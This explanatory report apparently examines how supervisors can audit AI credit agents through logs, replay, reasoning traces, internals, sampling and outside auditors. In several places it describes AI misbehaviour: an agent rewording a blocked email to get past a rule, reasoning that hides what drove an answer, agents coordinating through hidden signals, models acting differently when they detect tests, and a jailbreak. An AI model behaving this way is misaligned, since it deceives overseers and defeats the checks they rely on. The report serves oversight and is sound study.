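| Outputs | No answer | "Debts too high", if the letter is accurate | No answer | No answer |
| Black-box access | No answer for 3 March | How the system treats debts now | Only the current version | No answer |
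| Logs of inputs and tool calls | The credit report, including the car loan | The limit in the agent's instructions | The version that ran on 3 March | The permission the agent used |
| Written reasoning | Whatever facts appear in the text | A stated reason, which may not be the real one | No answer | No reliable answer |
| Internals | Perhaps some signs of which facts had influence | Perhaps some signs of the rule in use | No answer | No answer |

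Comparing the documentation with the refusal letter would lead the examiner to the right question, because debts at 35 per cent should not count as too high. With black-box access, the examiner could submit test applications at 35 and 45 per cent. If the system approved the first and refused the second, the limit would seem to work, and the mistake would probably be in the figures. The examiner would need the log to find the car loan. The log would also show whether the version tested in June was the one that refused the woman in March.

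Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that finding out what an agent did requires the record of its run, because its settings can only show what it could do.

### What an audit trail has to contain

Examiners need logs that form an audit trail, meaning a record made at the time that lets an outsider reconstruct who or what acted, what they did, when, and on what information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar standard from the Mills Review, a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Under that standard, both the FCA and customers should be able to establish what an agent did, under what authority, and with what outcome.

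*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log can fail to answer even the first. If the lender's log records that the agent requested a credit report but leaves out the report, the examiner will never find the car loan. Context is also easy to lose. An agent might try to send an email, be blocked, reword the message and then get it through. If the log contains only the final message, an auditor cannot tell that the agent may have been working around a rule.

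One missing field in a log can make a rule impossible to check, however much else the log contains. Suppose a lender requires an officer to approve every loan above $10,000. If the lender doesn't record approvals, no one can tell from the log whether it followed the rule.

Zhao, who also worked on that framework, extends it to general claims by firms, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check this claim, the firm has to specify which version of its policy applies, which emails and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it and who writes them, and how an auditor should decide. In a constructed example covering one month, the auditor compares the agent's log with the log of a server that issues permissions and with the mail system's delivery log. For one email, all three logs match. For a second, the user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window,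 but the server never issued a permission, and this email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. For a third, the agent's log lacks a field and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor cannot decide. To support the claim, the auditor would have to account for every email.

Firms often protect a log by storing a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. This helps auditors detect changed entries, but not actions that the agent never logged. To find those, an auditor needs a record that the agent does not write. At the hypothetical lender, the credit bureau's list of enquiries should match the agent's logged requests, and the bank statement should match its logged payments.

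Firms have a reason to keep thin records because, as Reed and colleagues explain, monitoring an AI closely produces evidence against the firm, while monitoring it lightly lets the firm plausibly claim ignorance of a failure. Voluntary logs will therefore probably be worst where a supervisor most needs them. The lender's AI supplier may also hold some of the records. FCA outsourcing rules already address a similar problem by requiring firms to ensure that the regulator has access to a supplier's data and premises.

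### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will make logs compulsory for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, from December 2027. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

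Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a lender and its supplier must decide whether to store something like the credit report. Standards bodies are still working on the details. In a September 2026 draft on how agents obtain permissions, Zhao found seven minimum audit fields, which included the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

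*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a different criticism, that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors can miss breakdowns in how people and the system interact. The lender's log might show that an officer approved a loan, but not that the officer had 72 seconds to do it and opened none of the documents.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. If no other law required longer retention and the woman complained in November instead of June, the lender might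 have lawfully deleted the log of her refusal, though the examiner could still read in the technical documentation how the provider meant the system to work.

### The case that agents are easier to inspect than people

On an optimistic view, AI agents are easier to inspect than people because software can log everything they do, replay their decisions and test them on altered inputs. A human loan officer forgets things and cannot decide the same application afresh.

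Logging every action takes little computer time. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's action before it happened and writing a tamper-evident record of it. If the lender's agents took 20 such actions on each of 10,000 applications a day, the delays would total about 28 minutes of computer time, spread over all the applications. But few developers have built this kind of logging. Of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two protected their records against tampering.

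Replaying a decision is harder. The lender needs the same model version, the same instructions and the same credit report, which the bureau may since have corrected. It also has to stop the replayed agent from sending a second letter or payment. Even then the answer may differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Reed and colleagues call an AI's precise response "unpredictable and irreproducible". That is fair for a single response, but an examiner can run the application 30 times to see how much the result depended on chance, which no interview with a loan officer could establish. Twenty-nine refusals would mean the woman's refusal was typical, while 16 would mean it depended largely on chance.

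Testing on altered inputs has the best evidence behind it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that edits a prompt, runs the model again and measures how often a behaviour occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said a short function returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The model had apparently relied on the range the old names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

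A complete investigation involved 5 to 15 experiments and cost roughly $1 to $2. At that price, investigating all 5,000 of the lender's daily refusals would cost $5,000 to $10,000. An agent that takes many steps would cost more to test than a model that answers one prompt. The examiner could remove the car loan from the woman's file and see whether the refusals stopped, or change only her postcode to test for discrimination.

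Experiments of this kind can miss a cause that nobody thought to vary. Karvonen and colleagues think many of their investigator's explanations are partly wrong or incomplete, although they trust the measured effect of each edit. Kolt (2026) argues more broadly in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring might not work for agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Altering inputs helps when decisions are hard to interpret, because an examiner can learn what changes a decision without understanding the model. It does little about scale, since somebody still has to choose which decisions to test.

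The optimistic view is therefore right about lenders that keep complete inputs and the exact version of the system they used. Without those records, an examiner can only test the system as it runs today, and no longer has a loan officer to question.

### How far to trust written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning looks much like a loan officer's note, but it is good evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through that written reasoning.

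Researchers often plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals the shortcuts it took. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

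Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Three methods of classifying the text gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

Models mention hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. These counts rely on keywords, so they may include cases in which a model mentioned the hint without acknowledging that it had followed it. Still, they suggest that a supervisor checking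 refusal letters should also ask for the stored reasoning, which the lender may not have if the supplier provides only a summary.

Exam questions with planted hints are very different from credit decisions, and most of the models tested are older than those a lender could use now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method for improving self-explanation that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The published results show that fluent reasoning can omit the factor that decided a case, but they don't measure how often a credit agent's reasoning would mislead an examiner.

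Even when a record is complete, readers may misjudge which part mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took small models' solutions to maths problems and restarted each solution 50 times from every step, to measure how much that step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. Two steps in one solution looked almost alike because each raised the possibility of an error. One had no effect, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised the chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far less well than they could have. If an agent lists five reasons for refusing a loan, an examiner probably cannot tell from the text which of them affected the decision.

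A model's reasoning can also look responsible while the model departs from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models kept to source texts that conflicted with the answers they would otherwise have given. In 65.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases. A reader without the original instruction could easily take Claude's reasoning for good judgement. An examiner therefore needs to see the agent's instructions alongside its reasoning. Otherwise, a careful paragraph about protecting a borrower could hide that the agent ignored the lender's 40 per cent rule.

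Reed and colleagues conclude that a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible account with "no necessary connection with the truth". The experiments support this, but they also show that many models do mention what influenced them, some of them most of the time, so the explanation is still useful as a lead. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a way to test such a lead by changing the factor that the reasoning presented as decisive and seeing whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied. If the agent cited the car loan but still refuses the woman when the examiner deletes it, the lender has given her the wrong reason, or at best an incomplete one.

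### The model's internals and Project Noor

Reading a model's internals would avoid relying on the model's own account. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents two Barclays analysts' method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a model represent. Researchers disagree about how readable those computations are. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped develop the view of AI as a black box, now thinks most neurons in a model are readable, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this.

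Karvonen and colleagues ran a practical test, which is more useful to supervisors. They gave an AI system a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Some versions of the system could also use one of three tools that read the model's internals, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. The tools may therefore be more useful for finding what a developer concealed than for explaining why a particular loan was refused. An examiner who has to choose should probably ask for the logs and a working copy of the system first.

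Project Noor aims to give bank supervisors their own tools for explaining AI models' decisions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs it with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the FCA. The project grew partly out of lessons from a scheme in which Hong Kong banks tried out generative AI (HKMA, 2025). According to BIS's *Project Noor* (2025), the partners aim to build a prototype that supervisors can use to verify how transparent a bank's model is, assess its fairness and test its robustness. It would show in plain language and pictures which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision was to changes in them. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their own models, and Noor would not set standards. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in August 2025.

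Independent tools would make supervisors less dependent on the bank's own explanations. But the BIS's examples are mortgage approvals, card limits and fraud alerts, where a model turns information about a customer into a decision. An agent that chooses which documents to request also shapes the information it decides on, so a tool that explains only the final decision would miss part of what happened. Supervisors also need staff who can use the results. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* notes that staff need enough technical literacy to challenge firms' models, but don't need to be able to build advanced models themselves.

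### Messages that people cannot read

The lender may divide an application among several agents, whose messages to each other will then contain some of the reasons for the decision. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends logging every such message, but the logs help only if people can understand what the agents wrote.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe two ways in which agents' messages might fail to show what the agents are doing. Their communication could drift beyond what people can follow, or they could coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary-looking text. For example, an agent that receives applications might start marking some "file complete, standard" and others "file complete", and the agent that decides might refuse more of the latter. Every message would be in the log,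 in plain English, but an examiner would see nothing wrong. As Young notes, earlier experiments showed that language models can hide reasoning in text in this way. Those experiments make the concern credible but do not establish that agents in actual use are doing this, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how multi-agent systems fail.

The examiner could alter inputs here too, by having another program reword the messages while keeping their apparent meaning, and then compare the decisions. If many decisions changed, the agents were probably responding to something in the messages the examiner could not read.

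The check becomes harder when the agents belong to different firms, such as a loan broker and a lender. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents) responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. Two firms whose agents contact each other directly may have no such operator. Each firm would then hold half of the record, and a supervisor would need access to both logs, as well as a shared reference number to match them. The consolidated audit trail for US share trading addresses this sort of problem.

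### Signs that the records are failing

A supervisor can check a lender's records by picking one refused application and asking staff to reconstruct the decision while the examiner waits. At 20 entries per application, the lender's log grows by 200,000 entries a day. Reading one day's entries at five seconds each would take about 278 hours, so nobody will read the whole log, and it is useful only if staff can search it. If staff need a week and help from the supplier's engineers to explain one refusal, the lender is not using the log for oversight, even if the log is complete.

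A missing model version is easier to spot. The entry for 3 March might name only "credit agent", or give a product name that the supplier kept when it replaced the model in April. The lender should also be able to produce the instructions and tool versions the agent used that day, because a change to any of them can alter a decision. If a stored application produces different results in March and June, and no one can tell whether the system changed in between, the examiner cannot rely on tests of the June system to explain the March decisions.

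An explanation that changes when the question is repeated is another warning sign. When someone asks an agent in June why it refused a loan in March, the model writes a new account from the records available to it. The examiner could ask the question ten times in separate sessions. If the agent cites the woman's debts six times and her short employment history four times, the lender should not present either as the reason until it has tested both by rerunning the decision with each one changed. Ten identical explanations would need the same test, because a model can give the same wrong reason every time.

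## Testing AI systems and sampling their decisions

An examiner can find out whether an agent follows the rules without understanding how it works. The examiner can test it with invented cases that have known correct answers, such as an applicant whose debts come to 41 per cent of income, which requires only black-box access. The examiner can also review a sample of its real decisions, which requires the lender's logs.

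### How many cases to check

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction $p$ of its decisions. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is sound is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ of them are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At the hypothetical lender, a breach rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten wrong decisions a day. A sample of 200 decisions would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the examiner would need to review 2,995 decisions, which would take about 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Ten examiners could finish in two and a half weeks.

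The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so a lender that makes a million decisions a day needs no larger a sample than one that makes 10,000. Rare breaches are the bigger problem, because the sample has to be roughly three divided by the breach rate for 95 per cent confidence. If the breach rate is 1 in 100, a supervisor has to review about 300 decisions, which takes about 100 hours. If it is 1 in 100,000, the review covers about 300,000 decisions and takes about 100,000 hours, which no supervisor can spend on one lender unless AI tools do most of the reading.

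A clean sample also doesn't prove that the agent never breaks the rule. If the agent broke it in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, the lender would still treat about one applicant a day wrongly, and an examiner who reviewed 2,995 decisions would have a 74 per cent chance of finding no violations.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the examiner picks decisions at random. A lender that chooses the files itself can leave out the bad ones, and bad decisions can also be missing from a log with gaps. This is a reason to draw the sample from an outside list, such as the credit bureau's record of enquiries. Reed and colleagues also warn of "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate, so a sample from March may not reflect its decisions in June. Reviewing 100 decisions a day for 30 days covers a month and takes the same 1,000 hours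 as reviewing 3,000 from a single day.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose a faulty update makes every decision wrong on one day in 1,000, and the agent makes no errors on the other days. The overall breach rate is still 1 in 1,000, but an examiner who takes all 2,995 decisions from ten randomly chosen days has only a 1 per cent chance of including the bad day. Drawing the decisions at random from the whole period restores the 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. Invented cases can have the same weakness, because 2,995 test applications that differ only in the applicant's name are little more than one test.

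Finally, the reviewer has to recognise a breach when they see one. The woman whom the lender refused on 3 March had paid off her car loan, and a reviewer who did not know that would have marked the refusal as correct. If reviewers recognise only half of all breaches, the examiner has to sample 5,990 decisions instead of 2,995.

Testing also assumes that the agent treats a test like a real case. Suppose the agent would normally fail 1 case in 1,000, but behaves correctly in nine of every ten tests where it would otherwise have failed. The failure rate in tests falls to 1 in 10,000, and the examiner needs about 29,960 test cases to be 95 per cent confident of seeing at least one failure. That many tests may be practical, because a computer can generate the applications and mark the answers. But the examiner cannot tell from the results how many failures the agent has suppressed. If it behaves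 correctly in every test, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

*Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

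The official emissions test took place in a laboratory, on rollers, and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed in the California regulator's laboratory, emitting about half the limit or less.

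The team ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the engines were already warm when the road tests began, so cold engines could not explain the difference. The third car exceeded the limit about tenfold on the mountain route but otherwise mostly stayed at or below it, which showed that a diesel car could meet the standard in much ordinary driving. Slides by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work, identify the two high emitters as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, and the third car as a BMW X5. They list the project's award as about $69,387.

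Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that three cars were too few to prove anything about diesels in general, and the gap did not by itself show that anyone had cheated. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by the Californian regulator CARB, describes how the road results led the two agencies to investigate further and demand an explanation, and how Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

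Other manufacturers' cars may have had similar devices. The ICCT, the research organisation that commissioned the American study, later reviewed tests of European diesels built before Europe introduced road testing in 2017. It found "suspicious" emissions in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group. Emissions above its threshold make a prohibited device likely but don't prove that one exists.

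Repeating the laboratory test thousands of times would only have produced more passes. The road measurements revealed the cars' real emissions because the software did not detect a test and because Volkswagen did not control the instruments.

### AI models can recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use during training, without anyone intending it.

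*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked which were tests. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for sessions in which the AI acted as an agent.

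Because the researchers asked the models directly, these scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted. But a model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after each session, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. An examiner who only searched the written reasoning for remarks about tests would have wrongly concluded that the newer model noticed them less often.

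*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in a programming benchmark, 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones.

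A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a supervisor only if it changes what the model does, and there is experimental evidence that it can. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. Recognition might also make a model look worse than it is, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model might behave badly in a test if it has concluded that nothing real is at stake.

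Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the examiner must check the claim that it schemes in no more than 10 per cent of real cases. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 per cent and the claim is false, even though the test rate was below the limit. They also prove that the differential cannot be worked out from an average over both settings. A model that misbehaves half the time in both settings has the same average as one that always misbehaves in real use and never in tests. The examiner therefore needs separate results for each setting.

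None of these studies measured credit agents, and the nine-in-ten figure above is only an illustration. A loan application in the lender's usual format probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than a benchmark question does, especially if the examiner builds the test from real applications.

### Firms that answer the auditor differently

A firm could also interfere deliberately. Supervisors usually announce an audit and often send their questions through a separate channel, so the lender's staff would know which applications came from the examiner. They could decide those more generously without changing how they treat customers.

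Something similar may have happened in Japan, where regulators checked for scam adverts by searching Meta's public advert library. Internal documents described in a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025) show that Meta worked out which searches people were using, ran them itself and deleted the fraudulent adverts it found. A prominent legislator then praised the improvement. Meta's spokesperson said this was not misleading, because the company had removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. But the regulators could no longer use those searches to judge how common scams were elsewhere on the platforms.

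*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the answers from the firm's audit channel cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. Any meaningful audit can be passed by some set of answers, so a firm that knows the questions and the pass mark can work out such a set and send it. Asking more questions through the same channel doesn't help, because the auditor still has nothing to compare the answers with.

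The firm may have to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends the lender 400 test applications, half from men and half from women, and allows a gap of 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The true gap is 6 points. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by half a point, so two changes are enough to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule. If $d$ is the true gap, $\varepsilon$ the permitted gap and $n_{\min}$ the number of applications in the smaller group, the firm must change at least

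$$\lceil (d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min} \rceil$$

answers. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The auditor may catch the firm by including some applications whose real outcome is already known, perhaps because customers have shared their decisions. Suppose the firm changes $m$ of $n$ answers, the auditor has $k$ known cases, and each has a probability $q$ of blending in with the rest. The chance of catching at least one changed answer is

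$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

The same sampling formula applies, with $qm/n$ as the breach rate. If two out of 400 answers are changed and $q$ is 0.8, an auditor with five known cases has a 2 per cent chance of detecting at least one change, and an auditor with 50 has an 18 per cent chance.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the firm answer a much larger set of cases and commit to its answers. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor retrieve a small selection without the firm learning which ones. Since the firm does not know which answers the auditor will check, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing. In simulations on credit card, criminal justice and hate speech data, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped little when the smaller group made up only about 8 per cent of the cases, because a few falsified answers can change a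 small group's average a lot.

Another remedy is to compare the audit answers with independently gathered data. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues simulated a firm whose real system gave women favourable results at 24 per cent of the rate for men, but whose audit channel appeared to meet an 80 per cent standard. Their auditor checked the audit answers against what users saw, inferring users' gender from their first names because the data did not state it. The inference was right 94.2 per cent of the time. Cross-checking 127 cases, out of a total budget of 750, gave a 70 per cent chance of detecting the manipulation. The auditor has to use outside sources, such as a census, to estimate the name method's error rate, because a firm that supplied the estimate could overstate the expected errors and hide its changed answers among them.

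*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the auditor a collection of cases with known correct answers. A public collection offers no protection, because the firm can prepare answers that look both fair and accurate on it. A private collection helps, but even unmanipulated models make mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate some wrong answers. The firm can exploit that tolerance. In the paper's simulations, firms could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 cases to 5,000 eliminated the room for concealment in only one of four settings.

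For a lender, comparison with the decisions customers received looks like the better check, because it measures how customers were treated and refused applicants have letters to prove it. The check still depends on an honest auditor, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers the possibility that the auditor is colluding with the firm.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When to choose it | Main weakness |
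|---|---|---|
| Announced tests | Before launch, after a major change, or for rare and dangerous situations | The agent or the firm may behave differently under test |
| Unannounced tests | When the supervisor suspects that customers get different treatment from auditors | Convincing test customers are hard to create in large numbers |
| Live sampling | To estimate how often an agent breaks the rules in use | Review takes time, and some errors look correct on file |
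| Outcome statistics | To watch a whole operation continuously, especially for discrimination | They arrive late and rarely identify the cause |

Before launch there are no real decisions to sample, so the supervisor has to rely on announced tests. These tests are also the only practical way to see how an agent would respond to a collapse in house prices or a new kind of fraud. A failure in an announced test is usually more informative than a pass, because a pass may only show how the agent behaves when someone is checking.

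Unannounced tests are common in research on social media. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, describes how bots or people act out set scenarios while researchers record what the platform shows them. A supervisor could likewise send test customers to the lender. But an invented person has no credit bureau history, so the authority would need legal power to create one or volunteers willing to apply under their own names. With 100 test applications, the chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 breach is below 10 per cent. They are more useful for checking whether a result from the announced tests, such as a refusal rate close to 50 per cent, also holds for customers.

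In live sampling, the examiner can wait until the agent has made its decisions before choosing which ones to review. That way, neither the agent nor the lender can know in advance which cases to handle with special care. The lender could still edit the file afterwards, so the examiner should check some details against records that the lender does not hold.

Outcome statistics, such as approval rates, defaults, complaints and the share of decisions that the lender later reverses, cover every decision without anyone having to read a file. They are particularly useful for detecting discrimination, which a reviewer often cannot see in a single case. Suppose the lender approves 50 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women. Each refusal may look defensible, but about 9,800 decisions for each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If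 men and women apply in equal numbers, the lender makes those decisions in two days. The examiner would then have to check individual files or test matched applications to find out whether differences in income and debt explain the gap.

Other outcomes take longer to appear. A loan that the agent should have refused may not go bad for a year, and an applicant whom it wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay. Complaints come sooner, but most people don't complain. If one in 50 wrongly refused applicants complained, ten wrongful refusals a day would produce one complaint every five days.

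Firms can also improve a statistic without reducing the harm it is meant to measure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) examines this danger for platforms that recommend content. A lender, for example, could cut its complaints by making the complaint form harder to find. Figures from outside the firm are harder to influence. In the Meta case, Singapore's police kept their own count and found that scammers had used Facebook or Instagram to reach more than nine in ten victims of fraud on social media. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam adverts fell by 96 per cent after it tightened its rules. But Meta's internal analysis found that its systems redirected adverts blocked in Taiwan to users in other countries, so the Taiwanese figure overstated the worldwide benefit.

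A supervisor can learn the most by comparing methods. Suppose the lender's agent breaks no rules in 3,000 announced tests, but examiners find 12 breaches in 3,000 live decisions. If the true breach rates were equal, all 12 would fall in the live sample only about once in 4,000 times. But the tests may have been easier than the real applications. To check, the examiners could run the same 3,000 real applications through the test channel, with the same version of the agent and the same data, and compare the answers with the original decisions. If repeated runs normally disagree in 2 per cent of cases, about 60 differences would be expected by chance, but the lender would need to explain 200.

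## Relying on auditors and outside evaluators

Reviewing 2,995 decisions at one lender takes about 1,000 hours. A supervisor of 50 such lenders would need 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 31 examiners. States have long dealt with shortages of examiners by having somebody else inspect. Company law requires large firms to hire an external auditor to check their accounts, and British financial regulators can make a bank pay for a review by a "skilled person", usually from an accounting or consulting firm, who reports to the regulator.

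Delegating oversight to outside evaluators saves public money, and with AI it may also give the state knowledge that it could not easily get by hiring. Hadfield argues that hiring more technical staff would not be enough, because AI companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced models and no established science predicts how a new model will behave. An evaluator who spends months inside an AI company can learn things that would not come out in a questionnaire.

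### When delegation adds to state capacity

An outside inspector is useful to a supervisory authority only if the inspector is competent, independent of the firm, able to see the evidence, and required to report serious problems to the authority.

Auditors' competence is easier to establish in accounting, where they check accounts against detailed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify.

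In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot separate their effects.

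An expert inspector still needs access to the right version of a system. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

The duty to report matters because an auditor's client is usually the firm being audited. After the bank BCCI collapsed amid fraud in 1991, Britain gave bank auditors a legal duty to tell the regulator about serious problems they found. Without such a duty, an auditor who finds that a lender's AI agents ignore its credit limits might tell only the lender.

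### Auditing accounts that AI agents helped to produce

The hypothetical lender's auditor has to judge whether its accounts contain a material misstatement, an error large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. The auditor can do much of this without understanding the agents. To check that the loans exist, the auditor can ask a sample of borrowers what they owe and compare the lender's payment records with statements obtained directly from its bank. The auditor can also recalculate the interest. These tests work equally well whether a person or an agent approved the loan.

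The allowance for bad loans is harder to audit because it is a forecast. The auditor normally compares earlier forecasts with the defaults that followed. But if the agents began approving a different kind of borrower in March, the lender's older loans are a poor guide to the new ones, and the auditor may have to build a separate estimate.

Auditors also test the controls that should prevent errors, since they cannot check every transaction by hand. With conventional software, they can often test an automated control just once or a few times. A program that blocks a loan above the limit today will block an identical loan tomorrow unless somebody changes it, so the auditor also checks who can change it. But an AI agent may treat the same application differently on two runs, and its supplier may update the model. The auditor therefore has to sample the agent's work throughout the year, as with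 a human clerk. Alternatively, the lender could put a fixed program between the agent and the payment system to block any loan above the 40 per cent debt limit. The auditor could test that program like other conventional software, but the program would not help applicants whom the agent wrongly refused.

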